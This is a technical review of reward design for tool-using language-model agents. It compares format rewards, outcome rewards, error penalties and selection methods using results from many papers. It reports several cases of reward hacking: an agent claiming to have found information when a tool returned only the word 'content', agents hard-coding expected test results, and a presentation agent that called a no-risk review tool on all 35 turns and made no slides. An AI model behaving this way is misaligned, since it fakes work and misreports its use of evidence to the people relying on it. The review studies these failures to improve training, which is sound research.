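Few developers would use a format reward alone, so it is more useful to compare the execution reward with and without a format reward. Ouyang and colleagues trained two of the models both ways. Adding the format reward lowered eight of the ten scores and left two unchanged. One model's score on HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems, fell from 91.5% to 86.6%, a difference of eight problems. Each figure comes from a single run, so some of the smaller differences may be chance, but there was no sign of a benefit. The format reward did help one model a little when the training problems were easy.

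The success of static checking complicates the case for rewarding only the final result. Ouyang and colleagues judged that it worked better than the outcome reward, which was for passing tests, in three of the four models. The static checker, Pylint, detects undefined names and unreachable code, which are better evidence of whether a program will work than the presence of a code block is. An extra signal can help if it provides that kind of information.

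These models also had no tool loop, so each wrote one program and never saw an error message. The study therefore tests whether to reward well-formed code, not whether to penalise mistakes that an agent can still correct.

### Calls made for show

An agent can make well-formed calls, which a rule-based classifier would not flag as errors, and still ignore what the tools return. In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) call this tool-call hacking, which they define as earning high rewards for valid calls and correct answers while reasoning in a way that doesn't depend on the returned content.

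Ma and colleagues retrained an existing research agent, DeepResearcher, with a larger set of tools and a reward for correct formatting and correct answers. Web searches made up 94.6% of its calls, and opening pages 3.2%. The agent may still have used the search results, since snippets may be enough to answer some questions. In a more direct test, the researchers replaced the text of a tool's response with the single word "content", and the agent wrote that it had found the information and went on to the next point. They print one example and describe the behaviour as consistent, but don't say how often it occurred.

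The format reward may have encouraged this, because the agent receives it for any well-formed call, whether or not it uses the result. But Ma and colleagues also attribute it to the reward for correct answers. If one tool happens to lead to correct answers early in training, the agent keeps choosing it and gradually abandons the others. The researchers didn't train a version with the answer reward alone, so the two causes are hard to separate.

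To address this, the researchers added more terms to the reward. The agent must say whether each result was helpful and cite the parts it used. Another term depends on whether the agent's opinion of a source changes when the researchers alter the source's text, and a judge model scores whether the cited evidence supports the answer. An agent trained this way answered 67.2% of questions correctly on HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents, compared with 61.7% for the retrained DeepResearcher. Before this training, the agent had also learned from examples written by GPT-5, so the rewards may not account for the whole gain. Still, the result is some evidence against the view that extra terms can only make reward hacking worse.

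Bonuses for calling a tool have worked less well. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) examines models that can crop and enlarge an image. With an outcome reward, one model's tool calls continued to help and did less harm. Adding a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used the tool increased both the benefit and the harm. In *OpenReward* (2025), which trains models to judge long answers, rewarding tool use even when the judgement was wrong led to excessive searching. Giving the reward only for correct judgements meant that models could no longer earn it just by searching.

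### What an outcome reward leaves uncorrected

Under an outcome reward, rStar2-Agent's tool errors levelled off with 10% to 15% of the tool calls in correct attempts still failing. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) argue in *ToolRL* that checking the final answer is too coarse a signal when an agent has to choose among several tools and fill in different arguments for each. If the census agent gave the wrong percentage, its reward would be the same whether it had chosen the wrong tool, searched for the wrong town or divided the wrong way round.

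Agents can also hack an outcome reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists rewarding only the outcome among the causes of reward hacking in agents. An agent may run a search and then guess the answer from memory, or write software that passes the tests by hard-coding the expected results. A model could seldom know the answer to a mathematics problem in advance, so such answers are harder to guess than the answer to the census question.

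An agent rewarded only for outcomes may also stop using its tools. OpenReward's model avoided them when only correct judgements earned a reward. In an early run in *ParaVT* (2026), which trains agents to analyse video, there was no penalty for skipping tools, and tool use fell from 2.5 calls per attempt to none within seven training steps. By contrast, *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that outcome-only training on mathematics raised one model's tool use from 2.2 to 6.8 turns per problem, more than the researchers estimated it needed.

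An outcome reward is not directly affected by the number of tool calls, so whether training makes calls more or less common probably depends on how useful the model's calls are at the start. Calls become more common if attempts that use them succeed more often than attempts that don't. If the model uses its tools so badly that it does better by guessing, training favours guessing, even without a penalty for errors.

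## The case for using errors without penalising them

Some researchers base the reward on the final result and use error labels to choose which attempts, or which parts of an attempt, the model learns from. This could avoid reinforcing failed calls without discouraging correct attempts, as long as the selection doesn't create a bad incentive of its own.

### Keeping the cleanest successes

Shang and colleagues trained rStar2-Agent with a method called GRPO-RoC, where RoC stands for "resample on correct". The model makes 32 attempts at each problem, although training will use only 16. Errors don't change an attempt's reward, which still depends only on the answer. The method then halves the group:

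1. It separates the correct attempts from the incorrect ones.
2. It keeps a random half of the incorrect attempts, so that the model still learns from many different ways of failing.
3. It gives each correct attempt an error score, which is the share of its tool calls that failed, plus an amount for faults such as writing more than one final answer. An attempt with no calls gets 0.5 in place of the share.
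4. It keeps half of the correct attempts, drawing them at random but with a probability inversely proportional to the error score.
5. GRPO computes advantages from the 16 attempts that remain.

If 20 of the 32 attempts are correct, the method keeps 10 correct and 6 incorrect ones. The mean reward is still 0.625, and every correct attempt it keeps gets an advantage of +0.77, however many errors the attempt contains. The census attempt, in which three of six calls failed, has an error score of 0.5. An attempt with one failure in ten calls scores 0.1, so it is five times as likely as the census attempt to be picked in any one draw.

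Under plain GRPO, the share of failed tool calls in correct attempts levelled off at about 15% for Qwen2.5-32B and 10% for Qwen3-14B. It kept falling in both models under GRPO-RoC. In a 300-step comparison, which Shang and colleagues show only as curves, GRPO-RoC also gave higher accuracy throughout on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, with shorter answers. In their main run, the first 300 steps with GRPO-RoC raised the 14B model's score from 3.3% to 72.1% on the 2024 exam and from 0% to 64.2% on the 2025 exam.

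The comparison is uneven because the plain version made 16 attempts per problem and GRPO-RoC made 32. Any sensible use of the extra attempts, such as training on all 32, might have produced some of the gain. The improvement also didn't extend to tool use in general. On BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests calls to many different functions, the model scored 63.1% before reinforcement learning and 60.8% after it.

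Shang and colleagues object that penalties risk reward hacking, are hard to tune, and are likely to discourage exploration early in training. They didn't train a version with a penalty, so their results show that selection beats plain GRPO but not whether it beats a penalty.

### Is selection a penalty by another route?

Filtering partly penalises errors, because a messy success is less likely to be kept and so gets less reinforcement on average than a clean one. This has much the same effect as multiplying its advantage by a smaller weight, as SEAL does with its error labels. As training makes clean successes more probable, other attempts must become less probable.

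But selection can't turn a correct attempt into a bad example, as a subtracted penalty can. At worst, training ignores a correct attempt that contains tool errors. Selection also has no effect when every attempt at a problem is wrong, so it never favours a wrong guess for being free of tool errors. This is an advantage for weak models. An agent can still gain by making easy tool calls, but only in attempts that reach the right answer.

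The drawback of selection is that the agent learns nothing about its errors on problems it always solves. By the end of rStar2-Agent's second training stage, more than 70% of the problems in a batch had only correct attempts, so Shang and colleagues moved to harder problems.

Selection also depends on the quality of the labels. Shang and colleagues made correct attempts less likely to be kept if they contained repeated phrases, and the model's scores got worse. The filter had been removing attempts in which the model checked a result by making two similar calls with different inputs. Shang and colleagues conclude that complicated rules in a reward can penalise useful behaviour, but this rule did harm even though it was part of the selection rather than the reward.

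### Does selection favour attempts with few calls?

The method assigns attempts without tool calls an error rate of 0.5 to encourage tool use. If it treated them as error-free, they would get the best possible score, and selection would favour answers worked out without a tool. With the default, an attempt without calls ranks below any attempt in which fewer than half of the calls failed, other faults being equal. It still ranks above an attempt that solved the problem in prose after its only call failed.

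Among attempts that use tools, those with fewer calls are more likely to be selected. If each call has a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others, an attempt with one call is free of errors 90% of the time and an attempt with ten calls only 35% of the time. The expected share of failed calls is 10% in both, but the inverse weighting strongly favours attempts with a score at or near zero. Selection could therefore push the model towards fewer calls, especially on problems that it can solve with either a short check or a long computation. The shorter answers under GRPO-RoC are consistent with this, but also with Shang and colleagues' explanation that the model writes less text to repair its mistakes. They compare accuracy and length but not the number of calls.

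Training can also select only from the attempts the model produces. In *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026), just 20% to 35% of attempts used a tool during training with plain GRPO. The paper's method returns to a tool call in an attempt, samples several new versions of the call and continues the attempt from each one to the end. This gives the model more successful attempts with tools to learn from, without a bonus for tool use.

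### Turning failed calls into practice

GRPO-RoC mostly discards the attempts in which the model made mistakes and recovered. Other methods focus on recovery from mistakes, because small models are often bad at it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO* that Qwen3-8B succeeded after an error only about 20% of the time on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, compared with more than 50% for Claude Sonnet 4. Qwen3-8B tended to repeat invalid calls until the conversation broke down.

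Fission-GRPO begins with ordinary GRPO on 630 decision points, each a conversation that has reached the next tool call. The model makes eight attempts at each. If an attempt is malformed or doesn't fully match the correct call, the method adds the failed call and an error message to the conversation and stores the result as a new prompt. Malformed calls get a standard parser message. For other mistakes, a second model writes a message like one a real tool might return. The model being trained then makes a fresh group of attempts from the stored prompt, and GRPO compares these only with one another. The method uses the newest failures first, so the model practises on mistakes it still makes.

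Such practice doesn't directly reward the agent for making errors, because the failed call is part of the prompt and training changes only the probability of what the model writes afterwards. The original failure also keeps its low score in its own group. A bonus for failing and recovering within a single attempt would be easier to exploit, since the agent could fail on purpose to earn it. If training rewards only the outcome, practice may still indirectly weaken the pressure to avoid errors, because the better an agent is at recovering, the less a first error reduces its expected reward.

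The results show no sign of that. Compared with plain GRPO, Fission-GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's success rate after an error by 5.7 percentage points and its error-free success rate by 1.75 points. The two models made errors on different tasks, so the success rates after an error aren't strictly comparable. Overall accuracy rose from 42.75% to 46.75%. When plain GRPO had the same number of updates, Fission-GRPO still led by 5 points in one setting and about 2.4 in another, so the gain didn't come from extra training.

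Much of the 4-point gain came from the error messages. With one generic message for every failure, accuracy was 44.00%, so recovery practice alone accounts for 1.25 points. The model that writes the specific messages has access to the correct call but is instructed not to reveal it. Two annotators judged 96% of 100 sampled messages free of leaks, but the paper's own example of an acceptable message gives the answer away by stating that the parameter "status" expects the value "OPEN". Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO without recovery practice, reached 44.88%, so the method's margin over the best alternative is about 2 points.

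Fission-GRPO also penalises some errors. Its reward includes a term for valid format, worth up to half of the maximum early in training and a third later, so a malformed call scores lower even before the practice begins.

In one file-management task, an earlier move had made a path invalid. The model trained with plain GRPO invented a parameter for the command that lists files, while the one trained with Fission-GRPO searched for the file and then carried on. This kind of recovery takes extra calls, so a developer who also penalised long attempts would discourage it.

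### Diagnosing before repairing

Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Failure makes the agent stronger*, train a model to write a diagnosis of a failed tool call before it tries again, an approach they call structured reflection. To create training examples, they take a correct conversation and break one of its calls by swapping it with the next one, repeating it, choosing another tool or corrupting the arguments. A language model writes the error message and drafts the diagnosis, and the original call serves as the correct repair. This produced about 5,000 examples, and two human annotators spent 18 days editing the diagnoses.

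In training, the model receives the broken call and the error message, then writes a diagnosis and a new call. The reward depends on how closely the diagnosis matches the edited one and whether the new call has exactly the right tool and arguments. The model loses reward for omitting the call or making the wrong number of calls, but not for the original mistake, which it didn't make.

| Model | BFCL multi-turn, before | BFCL multi-turn, after | Repaired on first try, before | Repaired on first try, after |
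|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1% | 7.1% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.0% | 14.9% | 2.4% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.3% | 20.8% | 9.6% | 14.9% |

The BFCL figures are averages of three runs. The repair figures come from about 1,000 calls that the researchers broke in the same ways as the training examples. Even on these calls, the best model repaired fewer than one in six on its first try. Asking Llama to reflect, without training it, raised its repair rate only from 0.7% to 1.5%, so the ability seems to need training. It is unclear how much of the BFCL gain comes from learning to repair, because the researchers didn't train a model on the same number of ordinary, unbroken calls.

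Su and colleagues acknowledge that broken examples can also diverge from the errors an agent really makes. Fission-GRPO avoids this by using the model's own failures, but its practice still begins with an error message. *ReGRPO* (2026) extends diagnosis to failures that produce no such message. In one of its examples, an image tool that should have described a smoothie describes the cutting board beside it. The call worked, but the model's low confidence triggers a short reflection that names the type of error, the evidence and a plan. The model then asks again about the smoothie.

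### Learning from some turns and not others

Selection keeps or discards whole attempts, so when it discards a successful attempt that contains mistakes, it also loses the good repairs. In *RS-Claw-Evolution*, Ouyang, Hou and colleagues (2026) work with single turns instead. Their agents analyse satellite data by writing Python that calls specialised tools. The researchers trained on 12 tasks and tested on 176 others.

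Before reinforcement learning, the model learns to imitate example trajectories, many of which contain a failed turn followed by a recovery. The method leaves the failed turn in the text the model reads but excludes it from what the model learns to write, so the model can learn to respond to an error without learning to make it. The table compares this masking with two alternatives.

| Training examples | 4B: accuracy | 4B: turns with errors | 8B: accuracy | 8B: turns with errors |
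|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8% | 45.8% | 19.3% | 53.1% |
| Error-free | 33.5% | 57.4% | 35.2% | 57.8% |
| With errors, all turns learned | 37.5% | 36.9% | 44.9% | 23.7% |
| With errors, failed turns masked | 41.5% | 31.6% | 46.6% | 18.0% |

Learning from flawless examples made errors more frequent. Ouyang, Hou and colleagues attribute this to the model never having seen what to do after a mistake. The flawless examples may also have been less varied, since they followed checked solutions to the same 12 tasks. Either way, the result is a reason for caution about methods that tidy up the training data, such as the one in *Guided by Trajectories* (2026), where a repairer rewrites correct but messy attempts so that the faulty code never appears. The comparison between masked and unmasked turns is better controlled, because both versions used the same trajectories. Masking reduced errors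 by more than 5 points in both models, though the smaller model solved only seven more test tasks and the larger only three more.

The same idea applies to reinforcement learning. If a correct attempt has a positive advantage, the method sets the advantage of the attempt's failed turns to zero. In the census attempt, training would reinforce the corrected search and the corrected script but not the calls that failed.

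The second half of the rule covers correct attempts with a negative advantage. These can't occur under a plain outcome reward, but they can here because the full reward deducts 0.25 per error and 0.1 per turn from the 10 points for success. The method doesn't apply the negative advantage to turns after the last error. In the census attempt, those turns would be the corrected script and the answer. The corrected search came before the last error, so training would still discourage it.

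The full method therefore does penalise errors, but one of the versions in the ablation uses only an outcome reward and the rule for single turns:

| Training of the 4B model | Accuracy | Turns with errors | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 41.5% | 31.6% | 17.4 |
| Outcome reward | 58.5% | 10.3% | 11.7 |
| Outcome reward and turn rule | 61.9% | 8.0% | 12.9 |
| Full reward, no turn rule | 63.1% | 7.7% | 13.1 |
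| Full reward and turn rule | 65.9% | 6.1% | 12.8 |

The agent solved six more of the 176 tasks when the turn rule was added to the outcome reward. Failed turns fell from roughly 1.2 per task to 1.0 even though the agent took more turns overall, so it didn't reduce its errors by doing less. The full reward did slightly better than the turn rule alone, but it also gives failed attempts credit for partial progress, so its advantage may have nothing to do with the penalty. Each result comes from a single run.

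Scoring turns separately can also reduce the share of tool calls that fail, without blocking any turns. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) trains an agent with a separate reward for each turn. On five mathematics tests, an average of 79.8% of the agent's calls ran without error, compared with 76.8% under plain GRPO, and the agent used code more often.

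### A penalty on the failed call alone

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFlex*, go one step further than blocking. Their agent saves its progress at several points and can return to any of them, so a complete attempt is a search with many branches. If a search succeeds, each turn with a malformed or rejected call gets a penalty *Q* of −1. The advantage of a piece of text in search *i* is

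$$A = \frac{\text{clip}(R_i + Q,\, 0,\, 1) - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where *R* is 1 for a successful search and 0 for a failed one, and "clip" keeps the sum between 0 and 1. For a failed call in a successful search, the sum is 1 − 1 = 0, so training treats that turn as if the search had failed. This is an error penalty in the full sense, because it makes the call less probable, whereas RS-Claw-Evolution's rule only stops training from making it more probable.

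It differs from a penalty on the whole trajectory in three ways. The other turns of the search keep their full advantage. The mean and standard deviation come from the results alone, so one search's errors don't raise the advantages of the other searches. And failed searches receive no penalty, so a wrong answer reached without tools gains nothing over a wrong answer reached with broken calls.

The table gives the advantages inside a correct attempt that contains one failed call, in a group of four. "Turn rule" is the version with an outcome reward.

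| Method | Two of four correct: failed call | Two of four correct: other turns | All correct: failed call | All correct: other turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty of 0.03 on the attempt | +0.97 | +0.97 | −1.73 | −1.73 |
| GRPO-RoC | +1 if kept | +1 if kept | 0 | 0 |
| Turn rule | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| TreeFlex | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

(When all searches in a group succeed, TreeFlex divides by 1 instead of the standard deviation. The row for the 0.03 penalty assumes that the other attempts have no errors.)

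TreeFlex can therefore correct errors on problems the agent always solves, which selection can't do, without discouraging the rest of the attempt. However, an informative failure counts as much as a careless one. Li, Cheng and colleagues describe the trigger as a malformed or rejected call in one place and simply as a failed call in another. The difference matters for software agents, which often run a test expecting it to fail.

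The penalty comes from FoldAgent, an agent for long tasks described in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025). It handles subtasks in temporary branches and keeps only a summary of each. Training subtracts 1 on every turn with a failed tool call, whether or not the attempt succeeds. Because clipping stops a failed attempt's score from going below zero, this is equivalent to TreeFlex's rule. Two other penalties discourage filling up the main record (−1) and straying from a branch's subtask (−0.2).

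With all three penalties, FoldAgent answered 62.0% of 150 difficult research questions, compared with 56.7% under plain GRPO, and solved 58.0% of SWE-bench Verified, up from 56.4%. It also averaged 19.2 tool calls per question, up from 16.0, and 96.5 per software problem, up from 79.5. The extra calls are probably due more to the penalty on the main record, which pushes work into branches, where the agent has more room.

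Neither Sun and colleagues nor Li, Cheng and colleagues tested the failure penalty separately. TreeFlex beat FoldAgent by 6 points on the research questions, but both had the same penalty for failed calls. On software tasks, where the failure penalty was TreeFlex's only penalty, training raised the share of problems solved from 51.1% to 54.9% and the average number of turns from 98 to 113. The agent evidently didn't respond to the penalty by doing less, but training with the outcome reward alone might have worked just as well.

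## When a penalty teaches an agent to avoid its tools

TreeFlex's agent took more turns after training with a penalty on failed calls. ToRL suggests that its penalty may instead have pushed a small model into writing overly simple code. Both outcomes are possible because an agent can reduce its penalties by making better calls or by avoiding calls that might fail. Which one training favours depends on how much the tool helps, how often calls fail and how large the penalty is.

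### The break-even penalty

Suppose an agent can answer a question directly or make one tool call first. It answers correctly with probability *s*₀ without the tool and *s*₁ with it, and the call fails with probability *e*. (The figure *s*₁ covers all attempts with a call, including those in which the call failed.) A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and a failed call costs *p*. The average reward is then *s*₁ − *ep* with the call and *s*₀ without it, so calling earns more only if

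$$p < \frac{s_1 - s_0}{e}$$

Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time with a tool and 50% without it, and 30% of its calls fail. The agent earns more by avoiding the tool once the penalty per failed call exceeds (0.60 − 0.50) / 0.30, or about 0.33. With a penalty of 0.1, calling the tool earns 0.57 on average, compared with 0.50 for answering directly. With a penalty of 0.5, calling earns only 0.45, so the agent would earn more by answering directly, even though it is right more often with the tool.

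If a wrong answer earns −1 instead of 0, the gap between right and wrong answers doubles, and so does the threshold, to 0.67. With a penalty of 0.5, calling the tool now earns slightly more on average than not calling it, 0.05 against 0. ToRL deducted 0.5 on this scale, which would not have discouraged code under the figures above. But if code had raised the model's success rate by only 5 points, the threshold would have been 0.33 and the same deduction would have discouraged it.

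The threshold differs from question to question. When the agent would be wrong with or without the tool, calling it brings no gain, so any penalty counts against calling. The threshold also depends on the classifier. If the classifier labels blocked pages as the agent's errors, *e* rises and the threshold falls, even though the agent's calls are no worse.

All this assumes that training follows the average reward. That holds for versions of GRPO that only subtract the group's mean reward, but also dividing by the standard deviation can give a small penalty much more influence. The extreme case is a group of two attempts, where the better one gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, however close their rewards are.

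Suppose, with the same figures as before, that only one of the two attempts calls the tool and that failed calls are equally common in right and wrong answers. Without a penalty, the attempt with the call wins 30% of these comparisons, loses 20% and ties 50%. A penalty turns a tie into a loss whenever the call failed, which adds 15 percentage points to the losses. The attempt with the call now wins 30% of the time and loses 35%, so training discourages calling, and does so equally whether the penalty is 0.01 or 0.5.

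### Raising the score with easy calls

Scoring the fraction of calls that are valid, as TFAS does, lets an agent raise its score without fixing its failures. An agent with one valid call out of two scores 0.5, and adding eight trivial calls that work, such as printing a constant, raises its score to 0.9.

An extra call raises the expected score only if its chance of working is higher than the share of the agent's earlier calls that were valid, so a difficult call can lower the score even when the agent needs it. If nine of an agent's ten calls were valid and it now needs a call that works 70% of the time, making that call lowers its expected score from 0.90 to 0.88. Repeating a call that is almost certain to work would raise the expected score.

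The penalty's effect also depends on how an attempt with no calls is scored, since the fraction of valid calls is then zero divided by zero, which is undefined. If the developer treats such an attempt as free of errors and gives it 1, skipping the tool scores the same as using it perfectly. TFAS gives it 0, so an agent can't score well by avoiding the tool completely. But a single trivial call then raises the score from 0 to 1, so an agent that could answer from memory has a reason to make a pointless call first.

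ToolSciVer also withholds credit from an attempt that skips a tool used in every correct attempt. Such an attempt must be wrong, so it loses only the small reward for a well-formatted reply.

### The agent that reviewed an empty slide deck

In *Learning to Present*, Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026) report the clearest case of an agent settling on safe calls. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to make business presentations. The agent has 14 tools for searching the web, writing an outline, creating and editing slides, reviewing the deck and declaring it finished, and it can take up to 35 turns.

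In training, output that the harness can't parse scores −2 and a call that fails scores −1. A successful call earns the improvement it makes to the deck's quality score, which runs from 0 to 1, plus a bonus of 0.01. (The paper also gives a deduction of 0.02 for failed calls, apparently in the environment's running score.) Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam intended these increasing rewards as a curriculum in which the model would learn to write calls that parse, then calls that run, then calls that improve the slides.

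For a while this worked. The untrained model finished 70.8% of 48 presentations, with an average quality of 0.544. After 200 training steps it finished 95.8%, with a quality of 0.724. Then it collapsed:

| Training step | Average training reward just before | Quality | Presentations finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −0.66 | 0.724 | 95.8% |
| 300 | −0.38 | 0 | 0% |
| 1,000 | About −0.1 | 0 | 0% |

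At step 300, the agent took two useful actions and then called the review tool on the other 33 turns. By step 1,000, it called the review tool on all 35 turns and made no slides. That tool returns success whatever state the deck is in, so the agent collected 35 bonuses of 0.01 without risking a failure. The training reward rose throughout because the agent made fewer and fewer failed calls. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam at first took the variation in reward at step 300 as a sign of healthy variety.

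Under the published rules, reviewing wasn't the best strategy. The review loop earned 0.35, while a finished deck of average quality would have earned about 1 in total, from its quality, 0.01 for each successful turn and 0.1 for finishing. But the loop was safe because it avoided the slide-making tools, which could fail.

Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam name three causes. The first is the bonus, which made a tool with no risk attractive. The second is that they set the weight of the KL term to zero, which removed the penalty for drifting away from the model's starting version. The third is that training compared only two attempts at a time, so every advantage was +1 or −1 and a large improvement counted no more than a trivial one. They did not train versions that changed these one at a time, so it is unknown how much each of them, or the penalties, contributed.

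They also point out that rewarding changes in a quality score is known to leave the best strategy unchanged. An agent can't profit by repeatedly improving and spoiling the deck, because it loses whatever it gained. But that guarantee doesn't cover the 0.01 reward, which the agent could collect repeatedly without changing anything.

The bonus may have mattered less than they think. Under the published rules, a call that adds a good slide should beat a review when only those two are compared, because it earns the same 0.01 and also improves the deck. The model should therefore have kept making slides as long as more than half of those calls worked.

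The training log suggests why it didn't. A successful call may have earned nothing in training, whether it created a slide or reviewed an empty deck. The paper gives the lowest and highest average reward in each stretch of training, and every figure is a multiple of 1/16, allowing for rounding, as one would expect from averages of 16 scores that were each −2, −1 or 0. The highest figure is exactly 0, but a batch of successful calls would have averaged at least 0.01 if the bonus had been included. If successful calls did earn nothing, only the penalties distinguished one call from another, and the best choice was a tool that never failed. This would also fit the good results at step 200, when the model had learned to avoid failed calls but still used more than one tool.

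Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam suggest penalising calls to tools that only report on the state of the work, or reducing the reward for these calls each time the agent makes one. Either change would stop this loop, but if successful calls really earned nothing, the agent would still have no reason to make a slide.

The final model made no errors and called a tool on every turn, so the problem would not have shown up in either an error count or a call rate.

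### Penalties early in training

An untrained agent is the most likely to learn to avoid its tools under the break-even formula. Its calls fail often, so *e* is large, and it hasn't yet learned to use the results, so it gains little from calling. If half its calls fail and the tool raises its success rate by 2 percentage points, any penalty above 0.04 outweighs the benefit of calling.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in words in *Learning When Not to Act*. They warn that strong penalties early in training may discourage an agent from exploring its tools, so that it learns to avoid them and never finds out when they help. They are discussing methods that penalise every call, successful or not, which corresponds to setting *e* to 1 in the formula. The same reasoning applies to an error penalty, although it falls on only some calls. Chen, Tang and colleagues don't test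 their claim directly, since none of the methods they compare with theirs applies a strong uniform penalty from the start.

Chen and colleagues' own method also discourages calls, but selectively. At least two of the 16 attempts at each question must be made without tools. The prompt forbids calls, and the software blocks any the model still makes. According to Chen and colleagues, ordinary training produced few tool-free attempts, so it gave little evidence of whether the agent needed tools. The method uses the reserved attempts to estimate *s*₀.

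The method then multiplies each attempt's reward by

$$d + (1 - d)\,e^{-(c - c_{\min})}$$

where *d* is the share of the 16 attempts that got the question wrong, *c* is the number of calls in the attempt and *c*<sub>min</sub> is the smallest number in any correct attempt. (The *e* here is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and attempts without calls always keep their full reward.) For a correct answer worth 1, the reward comes out like this:

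| Correct attempts at the question | With one surplus call | With two surplus calls |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 16 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 8 of 16 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| 16 of 16 | 0.37 | 0.14 |

On a hard question, the penalty for surplus calls is almost zero. This matters when one of the reserved attempts reaches the correct answer by a lucky guess, because *c*<sub>min</sub> is then 0 and every call in the other attempts counts as surplus. The penalty grows as the agent improves and more questions become easy for it. Because the penalty is a multiplier, a wrong answer worth 0 stays at 0 whether or not the agent used a tool, so a wrong guess never scores higher than a wrong answer reached with tool calls.

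Oddly, the formula as printed also applies the multiplier to the −1 score for an attempt with malformed tool use. On an easy question, one surplus call would therefore reduce the penalty for a format error from −1 to −0.37.

With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method had an average score of 58.2 on nine tests, compared with 54.2 for GRPO, and made an average of 1.48 calls instead of 1.81. The scores combine accuracy in mathematics with F1, which measures how much an answer's words overlap with the correct answer's. All of the reduction in calls came from questions that required looking up facts, where the average fell from 2.87 to 2.08. In mathematics it rose slightly, from 0.96 to 0.99.

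The method also changes how much individual tokens count in training, so the penalty isn't responsible for the whole gain. But removing only the penalty raised the number of calls on HotpotQA from 1.99 to 3.49 and lowered the score from 54.1 to 51.2, so in this case penalising surplus calls led the agent to search less and answer better. A much heavier penalty reduced accuracy, which fits the warning about suppressing exploration. The size of the penalty made little difference during roughly the first 25 training steps. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty term, since the model was still getting most questions wrong.

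The method protects against overuse better than against avoidance, because it guarantees that some attempts go without tools but not that any use them. Once an agent has stopped calling a tool, its groups contain no attempts with the tool, so the agent can't learn through GRPO that calling it would have helped. A developer who penalises errors might need to require a tool call in a few attempts in every group.

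### Avoidance without a penalty

Under the formula, an agent can also learn to avoid its tools without a penalty. If *s*₁ is lower than *s*₀, as it may have been in the early ParaVT run, calling a tool has a lower expected reward than not calling one, even when *p* is zero.

*OpenReward* gives some clues to the cause. Its 7-billion-parameter model decides which of two long answers is better, and it also avoided its tools when only correct judgements earned a reward. Without the usual bonus for choosing the right search tool, its responses became shorter and its performance dropped noticeably, though the paper shows this only as a training curve and gives no call counts. Doubling the bonus made no significant difference.

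The task makes guessing attractive because a random choice between the two answers is right half the time. The answers may also contain hints, because the researchers had a model write the better one with the source document and the worse one without it. RM-R1, a judge model trained on the same pairs without tools, reached 68.0% accuracy, while OpenReward reached 91.3% with its tools. But a model that hasn't yet learned to use search results can't reach that accuracy, and judging from the text alone may have been the quicker way to improve.

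If an agent makes fewer tool calls during training with an error penalty, that is weak evidence against the penalty unless the researchers also trained the same model without one.

### When fewer calls are an improvement

An outcome reward can also lead an agent to call tools too often. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* explains this with a condition much like the break-even formula. An agent should call a tool only if the call raises its chance of success by more than the extra penalty divided by the reward for a correct answer. Under a pure outcome reward the penalty is zero, so even an increase of one hundredth of a percentage point justifies a call.

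The paper's measurements suggest that models make many tool calls on questions that don't need them. It gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, the choice of using a tool on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. They averaged 0.53 calls per question on those they could usually solve without the tool and 0.58 on those they usually couldn't. Having the tool raised their average score on the hard questions from 16% to 46% but lowered it on the easy ones from 93% to 86%. Both changes are partly an artefact, because the paper sorted the questions by the same tool-free results it used as the baseline, which put lucky successes among the easy questions and unlucky failures among the hard ones. The near-equal call rates are less affected by this problem, and they suggest that many calls could be cut without losing correct answers.

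To test this, the researchers took models that had already learned to use Python through outcome rewards and trained them further with a penalty of 0.05 per call. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the penalty was subtracted only from the reward for correct answers. The table shows accuracy, with the average number of tool turns per question in brackets.

| Test | 7B, outcome only | 7B, with charge | 32B, outcome only | 32B, with charge |
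|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.3% (2.2) | 92.4% (0.3) | 94.1% (0.5) | 94.9% (0.1) |
| AIME 2024 | 40.0% (4.5) | 35.8% (2.3) | 56.9% (3.2) | 59.2% (1.5) |
| AIME 2025 | 23.3% (8.6) | 24.2% (2.5) | 54.7% (4.1) | 53.3% (1.7) |

The paper reports that tool turns fell overall by 66.7% for the smaller model and 60.7% for the larger, though the rounded figures in the table give 58% for the larger. Average accuracy changed little, falling by about 1 point in the smaller model and rising by about half a point in the larger. On GSM8K, the smaller model stopped making nearly all its tool calls with no loss of accuracy. Its one clear drop was 4 points on the 2024 AIME. That test has 30 problems, each attempted eight times, so the drop is equivalent to roughly one problem and could be chance. It could also mean that some of the calls the model stopped making on harder problems had been useful.

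The penalty was small compared with the reward. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time with one call loses 0.03 on average, so on the +1/−1 scale the call needs to raise its success rate by only 1.5 points to be worth making. A correct answer that took the maximum of 16 calls would still score 0.2, well above the −1 for a wrong one. The timing probably helped too, because the models already knew how to use the tool when the penalty began and were past the stage at which Chen and colleagues expect penalties to do the most damage. The researchers didn't test this by applying the same penalty from the start of training.

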